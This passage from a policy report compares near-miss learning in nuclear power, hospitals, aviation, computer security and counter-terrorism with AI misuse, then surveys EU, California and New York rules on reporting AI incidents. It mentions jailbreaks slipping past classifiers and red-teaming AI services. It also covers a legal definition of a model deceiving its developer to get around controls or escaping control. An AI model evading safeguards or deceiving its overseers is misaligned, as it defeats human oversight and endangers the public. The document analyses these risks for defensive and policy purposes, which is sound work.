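| What could have happened after generator A failed | Calculation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator B starts | 0.98 | 98% | Core safe |
| Generator B fails, steam pump works | 0.02 × 0.95 | 1.9% | Core safe |
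| Generator B fails, steam pump fails | 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.1% | Core damage |

The event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, 50 times the original figure. B's success doesn't reduce that chance to zero, because B might have failed. The estimate also depends on why A failed. If A failed because of a faulty part from a batch that B also uses, B's chance of failure might be 20%, which would raise the chance of core damage to 1 in 100.

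When equipment breaks but nothing else goes wrong, analysts use a related method to estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Hunter's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) estimates that a relief valve that failed to open at the South Texas plant raised that chance by about three in a million.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) started with 165 reports from plants, selected 24 for closer study and identified nine precursors among them. An inspection finding added a tenth. Most faults count as precursors if they add at least a one in a million chance of core damage. For events such as a sudden shutdown, the threshold can be higher and depends on the plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant had a six in a million chance of leading to core damage, but it did not count because Waterford's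 threshold was 18 in a million.

Counting precursors would still be a poor measure of the danger. Of the 74 that the programme found from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing just those two would have removed most of the risk but barely changed the count.

These figures depend on decades of data about how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and on analysts knowing which combinations of failures are dangerous. They are least reliable for failures nobody has imagined.

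### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and to study operating experience systematically. In December 1979, the electricity companies with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise bad habits that no regulation forbids. They watch people at work, interview them and rate the plant. INPO also analyses events across the industry and tells members what to learn from them. The next inspection team will ask what a plant did about these lessons, so the plant cannot easily dismiss them as irrelevant.

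INPO has no legal power to close a reactor, so it relies on pressure from other companies and from insurers. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the electricity companies own jointly, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even before an accident.

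The companies accept this because an accident at one plant threatens them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The regulator also backs up the institute's pressure. In 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without enough effect, but peer pressure worked better there once the regulator had acted. Early in 1988, INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the company's management, and senior executives left soon afterwards.

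INPO's effect is as hard to measure as that of ASRS. American plants became more reliable in the decades after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. Inspections also did not catch everything. According to an earlier annual report by the NRC, the last precursor with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage was discovered in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

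INPO is still close to the regulator, and the two prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. This closeness gives the NRC access to practical knowledge, but it also means the public has to trust an inspector whose members are the companies it inspects and whose detailed ratings stay confidential.

### Why medicine learned less from more reports

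Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation but benefited from it much less. England and Wales launched a National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. By the late 2010s, it received about two million reports a year, nearly 20 times as many as ASRS.

Even so, the reporting system missed most of what went wrong. A 2007 *BMJ* study by Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared one English hospital's reports with the medical records of 1,006 admissions. They found 324 safety incidents, a term that in medicine includes events that did no harm. Staff had reported only 54 of them (17%). The system did even worse on serious cases, picking up six of the 110 admissions in which a patient came to harm. A 2012 review by the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

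One reason is that harm is harder to recognise in a hospital than on a runway. Patients are already ill, and a doctor may mistake the effect of a wrong dose for a symptom of the disease. But this doesn't explain why so many of the reports that did arrive changed so little. In 2016, Imogen Mitchell and colleagues published interviews with patient-safety experts, who blamed poor processing of reports, little involvement by doctors, a lack of money and too little visible action afterwards. The lack of visible action makes the other problems worse, because people stop reporting when nothing happens.

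Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both aviation and health care, argued in the same year that hospitals had copied the wrong part of aviation's system. They treated a large number of reports as a success and investigated too few of them well. In Macrae's view, aviation's strength is picking out the reports that reveal a new or serious risk and making sure someone acts on them. Aviation doesn't always manage this, as the collision near Reagan National shows, but the criticism of hospitals still holds.

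Hospitals also tend to choose weak fixes. The cancer drug vincristine is safe to inject into a vein but usually fatal if injected into the spine by mistake. Doctors knew this for decades, but hospitals relied on labels, training and warnings, and patients kept dying, including a teenager in Nottingham in 2001. A better fix is to supply the drug in a small drip bag that is hard to connect to a spinal needle. The bag protects patients even when a tired doctor forgets the warning, but hospitals and manufacturers have to change how they prepare the drug.

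### How near misses mislead

People can mistake a near miss for a success even when they know all about it. In an experiment that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in *Management Science* in 2008, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

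In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on through bad weather or stop and wait. All of them received the same information about the chance of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. They remembered the odds correctly but were less worried by them.

Nobody could die in these simulations, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how strong it is in a control room. Feeling safer after a good outcome can also be reasonable. If the odds are uncertain, a long run of successes is some evidence that the danger is small, but it is a mistake to count a lucky escape as one of them. In later work, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people became more careful when the description of a near miss drew attention to how nearly the disaster had happened, and less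 careful when it stressed that they had come through unharmed.

Something similar may have happened before the midair collision over the Potomac. Homendy (2026) told the US Senate in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye. This had worked so many times that a busy controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. False alarms made matters worse. An earlier study estimated that 81 to 87% of controllers' automatic conflict alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. When the alert for the impending collision came, the controller responded in about six seconds, but by then the aircraft were about 20 seconds apart.

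*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* applies the idea to people who rely on AI systems. Each satisfactory answer can increase their trust, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism and does not measure how often it happens.

### The dispute over accident ratios

Safety managers have long hoped to predict the number of serious accidents from the number of smaller events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Many companies drew these ratios as a triangle and concluded that reducing the minor events at the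 base would also reduce the serious injuries at the top.

This makes some sense, because where small and large accidents have the same causes, such as poor maintenance, preventing the small ones should prevent some of the large ones. But the proportions vary between industries and with what people choose to report, and nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original records have not survived. The most serious objection is that many disasters have different causes from everyday injuries. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

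A hypothetical factory has 1,000 minor events a year. Of these, 990 are slips and falls, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning into a disaster. The other 10 are gas leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Halving the slips and falls would cut total events by almost 50%, but expected disasters by only 4.5%. Halving the gas leaks would cut total events by 0.5% and expected disasters by 45%.

Recent aviation figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. In *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, Ryan (2026) reports that the most serious cases in the United States rose by 44% while the total fell slightly. The serious cases are few, so part of the rise may be due to chance, but a manager who watched only the total would have thought safety was improving.

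AI developers face the same temptation when they count blocked requests. A fall in scam emails is welcome, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

### Luck and defence in a failed misuse attempt

Attempts to misuse AI often fail, and the developer's next step should depend on why. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's faulty login details may have protected some victims, but no safeguard had succeeded, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes. In the case of the rocket group in Yemen, Anthropic should credit the blocked requests to its defences but treat the failed test launch as luck.

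The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its classifier misses 1% or 10% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and thinks the two equally likely. Over the following year, it learns of ten such requests, none of which led to harm. If the classifier blocked all ten, the chance that it is the weak version falls to 28%:

0.9¹⁰ ÷ (0.9¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.28

But suppose the classifier missed one of the ten, and no harm followed only because the user made an error. The chance that it is the weak version then rises to 81%:

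(10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) ÷ (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.81

In both cases, the developer could truthfully announce that ten attempts had caused no harm. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which would not be true of requests from a persistent attacker, and that the developer knows about every request, including those its classifier missed.

Developers can assess a near miss as nuclear analysts do, by asking how likely harm was given what had already failed. If a jailbreak got past both the refusal training and the classifier, and a bank clerk then stopped the fraud on a hunch, most of the defences failed. The developer should respond almost as it would if the customer had lost the money. A routine record may be enough if the first safeguard stopped the request and three more stood behind it. But a safeguard that worked is still worth re-examining when the attacker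 can try again.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a rule with a similar effect. Before releasing a model, a developer would write its argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. Anything that later weakened one of those claims, such as a failed safeguard, would count as an "incident" that the developer had to report, even if it had harmed nobody. However, the rule would not cover dangers that the developer had left out of its argument.

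### Which conditions AI shares with these fields

AI developers have the same basic reason to study near misses. The worst forms of misuse are rare or have not yet happened, while smaller attempts are common. Developers' conversation logs are, in one respect, better evidence than aviation had in 1976. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all the largest companies, so they may have the same reason to inspect one another as nuclear companies do.

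AI incident reporting lacks most of the institutions that made near-miss reports useful in aviation and nuclear power. The AI Incident Database was modelled on aviation's, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that it depends mainly on news stories and has no investigators who can establish what went wrong inside a system. Since its editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one. AI has no established equivalent of NASA, which receives confidential reports in place of the regulator through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and no insurer that bases premiums on peer inspections across the industry. New laws on reporting AI incidents may fill some of these gaps.

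Other differences would remain even with better institutions. ASRS depends on people who made an honest mistake and want to prevent the next one. Fraudsters won't report themselves, and ASRS protections exclude deliberate violations and crimes. NASA can delete names because it wants to know how a mistake happened, whereas an investigator of misuse often needs to know who did it. A reporting system for AI could still protect the bank clerk who spots a fraud or the engineer who admits that a classifier was switched off, who may be the people it most needs to hear from.

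The mathematics of precursors transfers less well to AI misuse. A diesel generator fails by accident, but an attacker may look for the moment when the backup is out of service. AI systems also change within months, so developers cannot build up decades of failure rates for one design. Fields that face deliberate attackers have had to find other methods. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. But those 15 are ready only for cases where the organisation running the system cooperates and the user has limited skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the system itself.

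The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and argues that learning which nuclear policies would fail for AI is also valuable. The studies of domestic safety rules are among the more optimistic in the review. For AI, the methods in this group are most promising for failures inside a company, such as a safeguard that nobody tested or a warning that nobody passed on, because those failures have ordinary causes even when an attacker is the first to find them.

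## Learning from attackers in computer security, site protection and counter-terrorism

American pilots got a confidential reporting system in 1976, but in 1988 nobody was in charge of security on the internet. The network linked more than 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories, and each site handled its own security. In November 1988, a single program disrupted most major American research centres overnight.

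### The Morris worm and the first response team

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the program on the evening of 2 November. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It got in through software flaws and easily guessed passwords, and spread within local networks through a feature that let computers accept connections from each other without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but it copied itself onto the same machines so often that they became too slow to use.

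Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by the audit agency of the US Congress, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely.

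The harm was limited partly by luck, because the defences had already failed and only Morris's choices kept the damage small. Experts told GAO that a slightly different worm could have erased files, or altered them for weeks before anyone noticed.

University programmers took the worm apart and published repairs for the flaws by late the next night. Most sites were clear of it by Friday evening, two days after it appeared. But people who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and passed on advice by telephone and fax. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which made the repairs harder to get. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no specialist on site to judge which repair was reliable. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the disruption delayed it by more than a day.

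A series of break-ins later that year taught defenders more about how attackers behave. The intruders used a flaw in a file-transfer program. The University of California, Berkeley, had sent out a fix in October, but other suppliers had not, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still waiting for one when the intruders arrived. The research organisation MITRE had fixed many of its computers, but the intruders found one it had not, probably by trying machine after machine. They then created hidden ways back in that would keep working after the sites fixed the flaw.

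These break-ins exposed two problems that accident investigators rarely face. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw is, so users have to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw. Installing it late may not remove an attacker who is already inside.

In mid-November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Five people ran its coordination centre, and more than 100 specialists were on call. CERT gave people one place to report attacks and find reliable fixes, which they had badly needed on the night of the worm. It became the model for response teams around the world.

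CERT had no authority over sites or suppliers, however, and could only make recommendations. One large supplier told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 versions of a repair, each needing careful testing, and that sending a repair to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Even free repairs often went unused, because many of the people who ran research computers did so part-time, alongside other work.

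### Shared names and publication deadlines

As the number of known flaws grew, security companies kept separate lists and gave the same flaw different names. A customer who received two warnings could not easily tell whether they described the same flaw. In January 1999, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list. The list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened that September with 321 entries, each with its own identifier. A system's owner can use the identifier to match a warning to the right repair and check which machines still need it.

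Defenders also had to agree on when to publish flaws. At first, CERT kept a flaw secret until the supplier had a fix, and some suppliers took months or years. From 1993, frustrated researchers published the details on a mailing list called Bugtraq, which pressured suppliers but also informed attackers. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise, in which the finder usually publishes after an agreed period even if no fix exists. In October 2000, CERT adopted a standard period of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, later popularised 90 days.

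Some evidence suggests that publishing a flaw makes suppliers act. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw was public, a supplier was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A publication deadline therefore gives an organisation like CERT some influence over suppliers, even though it cannot give them orders. Unlike sudden publication, it also gives a careful supplier time to prepare.

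### The Cyber Safety Review Board

CERT and CVE helped people repair individual flaws, but neither was designed to explain why a large organisation kept making the same kind of mistake. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to look for such causes behind major attacks, much as the NTSB does for crashes. Its members came from government and private companies. According to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*, the board's reviews covered the Log4Shell flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 break-ins to Microsoft Exchange inboxes.

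The board's 2024 Microsoft review covered a break-in in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Without an outside investigator, other companies might have kept drawing lessons from an unconfirmed explanation.

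Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for the problems the board found, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence or carry out its recommendations. Some members worked for competitors of the companies under review, so they had to step aside from some cases.

The board did not last long enough to show whether its advice prevented later attacks. On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board's (SecureWorld, 2025). At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine large US telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*.

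Members of Congress have since proposed two replacements that would also investigate attacks involving AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes a House bill, introduced on 18 November 2026, for a board with no regulatory or enforcement power. A Senate proposal would let its board subpoena evidence and collect anonymised reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Subpoenas would help when a company is reluctant to admit what it doesn't know. Under either bill, though, someone else would have to make the company act on the findings.

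### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC has the authority over nuclear plants that CERT and the review board lacked over computer systems. In 1991, it began staging mock attacks, in which a team playing intruders tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core, and the plant's guards have to stop them.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) analyses the reports on all 80 evaluations up to September 2001, each of which could include several exercises. When plants used only the defences in their official security plans, the guards lost at least one exercise in 19 of 35 evaluations (54%). When plants had prepared with extra guards, training or barriers, the guards did so in 10 of 45 evaluations (22%).

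The plants could strengthen their defences because the NRC gave them up to a year's notice. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants had used more guards than their security plans required, 80% more on average. GAO counted only 45 evaluations as strengthened, so at least seven of those it counted as normal must also have had extra guards. The failure rate on an ordinary day may therefore have been higher than 54%.

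Other totals differ. GAO's figures give an overall failure rate of 36%. *Inadequate Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (Brian, 2002) quotes the head of the test programme as telling Congress in 2002 that 46% of tests had revealed a significant weakness. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, counts failures at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47%. None of these sources explains the difference, but guards failed in more than a third of the tests by every count.

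#### What happened after a failure

If a mock attack exposed a severe weakness, the plant had to put temporary protection in place until it made a permanent repair. The permanent repair could take nearly five months, because the NRC took an average of 98 days to issue its report and then gave the plant an average of 51 more days.

Some of the improvement could also be temporary. A plant that had hired extra guards for the test could dismiss them afterwards because they were not part of its security plan, and the next test might be eight years away. The Department of Energy, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, prevented this by requiring sites to keep any defences they added for a test. The NRC also had no routine way to collect the findings of its regular security inspections and share them with other plants.

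The tests were easier than a real attack might have been. The intruders were often off-duty guards or managers with no training in attack tactics, and many carried rubber guns, so referees had to guess who had been hit. The NRC never tested some capabilities that plants were supposed to expect from attackers under its own rules. The official in charge said that a full test would have produced too many failures, which might have ended the programme. A red team can thus face pressure to make its tests easier so that it isn't shut down.

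The NRC objected that GAO's report focused on the period before September 2001 and that many of the problems it described were minor. Some are hard to dismiss, such as a guard sleeping on duty for more than half an hour. GAO also had little newer evidence to examine, because the NRC had suspended its regular security inspections and mock attacks after September 2001.

#### The tests today

In 2003 the NRC raised the standard that nuclear plants must meet, and a 2005 law required a mock attack at each plant at least every three years. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command now help plan the attacks, and electronic equipment simulates the weapons. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

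At most two of the 18 sites (11%) therefore had an ineffective exercise, a much lower share than before 2001. The comparison is rough because the NRC has changed both the standard and the tests, and it keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Still, plants now face realistic tests every few years and must fix the problems these reveal, which is good evidence that red-teaming can change practice when a regulator enforces it.

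After the 2026–2028 round of tests, the NRC plans to stop running the attacks itself and instead watch a single exercise that each plant conducts. It expects this to cost less and to make plants better at finding their own weaknesses. But a company that plans its own test has a reason to choose an attack it can defeat, and Brian objected to a similar proposal in 2002.

### Airport red teams before and after September 2001

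The FAA also had legal authority over security, but its red team had much less effect. The team tried to smuggle mock weapons and bombs through airports. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders from 1995 to 2001, says that the team succeeded about 90% of the time and that officials told it to cover up its findings (AviationPros, *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*). In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, Dzakovic (2003) argued that secrecy had allowed the weaknesses to persist.

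The 90% figure is Dzakovic's own, but official sources agree that screening was poor. In 2000, GAO reported that screeners had missed 13% of dangerous objects in FAA tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and that performance had since worsened. It blamed low pay and rapid staff turnover, which the FAA had known about for years. The Office of Inspector General's *IG Testifies Before National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (2003) also describes significant weaknesses before the attacks, along with pressure to control the cost of security.

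The evidence for a cover-up is weaker. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, announced that an investigation by the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, had confirmed gross mismanagement of the red team and a resulting danger to public safety. Gross mismanagement is a lesser charge than deliberate suppression.

It is also uncertain whether acting on the red team's findings would have stopped the attacks of 11 September 2001, although Dzakovic believes it would have. The FAA allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, and the hijackers probably took advantage of this. Better detection of guns and bombs would not have stopped people carrying permitted knives. A red team could have helped only if someone had asked it to test the rules as well as the screeners.

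#### The 2015 tests

After the attacks, the government created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over airport screening. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers working for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got prohibited items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The full results are classified. That November, the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the tests had found failures in technology, procedures and staff performance, but he gave no failure rate.

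This time, the response was quick. The secretary of homeland security removed the TSA's acting head on the day the figures became public, and ordered new training and procedures. The TSA then retrained its screeners and cut back on faster screening for passengers it had not checked in advance.

Two years later, the inspector general announced that another round of covert tests had found weaknesses in all three areas. ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. If both leaked figures are correct, screening improved only a little, and even that difference could be due to changes in the tests. The officials in charge used their authority, but new training could not solve a problem that was partly in the equipment.

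### How Aum Shinrikyo learned from failure

Attackers can learn from their own failures too. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with money and trained scientists, and from 1990 it repeatedly tried to kill large numbers of people. A 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members, gives one of the fullest accounts of its weapons work.

The cult's members first released what they thought were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo, but no one is confirmed to have fallen ill. In 1993, people living near one of the cult's buildings in the city complained of a foul smell, and officials took samples. Laboratory tests years later showed that the cult had released a harmless strain of anthrax.

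The cult had also started chemical work, and came to rely on the nerve agent sarin. It tried and failed at least twice to kill a rival religious leader, poisoning one of its own members in the process. In June 1994, it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it. Seven people died within days, an eighth died years later, and hundreds were injured.

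Aum's biological attempts failed, but the cult still had the intent, money and staff to try another technique. Anyone who knew only of those failures might have dismissed it as incompetent.

#### What the authorities could have known

| Date | Evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer who opposed the cult disappeared with his family, and his relatives found a cult badge in their home | Police did not establish until 1995 that cult members had murdered them |
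| Summer 1993 | Neighbours complained about smells from the cult's building in Tokyo | Officials took samples but did not identify the bacterium |
| June–July 1994 | Investigators identified sarin in Matsumoto within a week | Police focused on a local man whose wife was among the victims |
| November 1994 | A police laboratory found traces of sarin production in soil near the cult's main compound | Police prepared a raid, which took place in March 1995 |

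A missing family or a bad smell was too little evidence to expect officials to predict a chemical attack. By November 1994, though, they had evidence of a very rare weapon both at the scene of a mass poisoning and next to the property of a group with a motive. The raid came four months later. Separate regional police forces held different parts of the evidence, officials were wary of investigating a religious organisation, and no Japanese law specifically banned producing sarin.

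The cult used the time to adapt. After the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the soil findings on 1 January 1995, the cult destroyed most of its sarin to hide the evidence. When its leaders learned in March that a raid was coming, members hurriedly made more. On 20 March, they released it on the Tokyo subway to disrupt the investigation, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

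The newspaper report may have saved lives, because the sarin the cult made in haste was weaker. But it also warned the cult while it was still free to act. Publishing what investigators know about an attacker can be most dangerous after they discover the threat and before they are ready to stop it.

A doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto recognised the symptoms in television reports from Tokyo and faxed advice to hospitals. As with the Morris worm, information spread faster through individual experts than through any official system. After the Tokyo attack, Japan banned sarin in April 1995, and a 1996 law made it easier for regional police forces to work outside their own areas.

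### Authority, speed and adaptation

| Case | Who could demand repairs | How quickly lessons spread | How attackers could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm and later break-ins | Nobody across the whole internet | Repairs appeared in about a day, but many sites took weeks to recover | Look for computers without the repair |
| Nuclear plants before 2001 | The NRC | Permanent repairs took months, with little sharing between plants | Use tactics that the tests left out |
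| Airports before September 2001 | The FAA | Known problems continued for years | Use items that the rules allowed |
| Airports in 2015 | The Department of Homeland Security | Retraining began within months | Exploit weaknesses that retraining did not fix |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Police, but authority was split between regions | Evidence took months to lead to a raid | Change weapon, target and timing |

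Authority seems to have been necessary for lasting repairs, but it wasn't enough. The FAA had plenty of authority, yet known weaknesses lasted for years. The later nuclear tests differed because the NRC combined its authority with realistic attacks, mandatory corrections and regular retesting.

Sharing information quickly mattered most when attackers could easily move to another target. In the 1988 break-ins, a repair at one laboratory did not protect the others. That problem remains, although the US government can now order its civilian agencies to repair known flaws. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered these agencies in June 2026 to prioritise repairs by risk.

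### What carries over to AI

A company that runs an AI model as an online service can protect the whole service by changing a classifier once, whereas the defenders of 1988 had to wait for thousands of sites to install a change. Quick sharing between companies still matters, because attackers can switch models just as the intruders of 1988 moved on to unrepaired computers.

The nuclear tests also suggest rules for red-teaming an AI service. Testers should attack the version that customers use, with little warning, and the developer should keep any protection it adds for the test in place afterwards. Someone other than the developer should choose the attacks and confirm the repairs. Like CERT originally, most outside testers of AI models can now report a weakness but cannot order anyone to fix it.

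Shared identifiers carry over only partly to AI. A CVE number usually refers to a specific flaw in a specific product, whereas one kind of jailbreak may work on many models in endless variations. Sinha and colleagues propose keeping one list for general classes of weakness and another for specific cases, as computer security already does. Developers could then tell whether a new report describes a new problem or another version of an old one.

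Much less of this applies to open-weight models. Computer owners usually want security patches because they are the potential victims, but someone who misuses a downloaded model is the attacker and has no reason to install a safer version. Coordinated disclosure can therefore help only with the developer's next model. Red-teaming is most valuable before release, and testers should assume that attackers can study and alter the whole model.

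After a model is released for download, defenders have to look for the attacker's activity outside the model. They can repair the software that an attacker would target, or train bank staff to recognise a new kind of fraud. Weapons work may leave physical evidence. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists worked in private, but neighbours noticed the smell and a laboratory found the residue. Such evidence could still expose someone who used a downloaded model, if the people who find it can quickly reach someone with the power to act.

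## Reporting and sharing AI incidents

A developer that discovers serious misuse of its model can often keep the discovery to itself. The EU and California now require the largest developers to report the worst harm to a public authority, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The EU and state laws use terms such as "serious incident" and "critical safety incident", which cover far fewer events than "incident" alone.

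### Who must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 or later. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

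Sidhu and colleagues compare the Act's definition of a serious incident with others. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines for general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

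California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
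- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The event must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

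New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but a shorter deadline. An earlier version set a different threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York developers must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California developers must report only once one has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This matters for misuse because a developer may suspect for weeks that its model helped an attacker before anyone can prove it.

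| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | Companies that supply the systems, to national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
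| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |

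Both states also require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Neither state law has yet produced a public summary. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no earlier one. New York's is due a year later, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Both summaries will combine reports and remove names, so Californians will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) observes.

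### Three events under the definitions

Suppose a classifier blocks a user's request for help with a biological weapon. In a second case, a fraudster uses AI-written messages to steal $200,000 from a company. In a third, a tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons, and privately reports it to the developer.

| Event | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California and New York | AI Incident Database |
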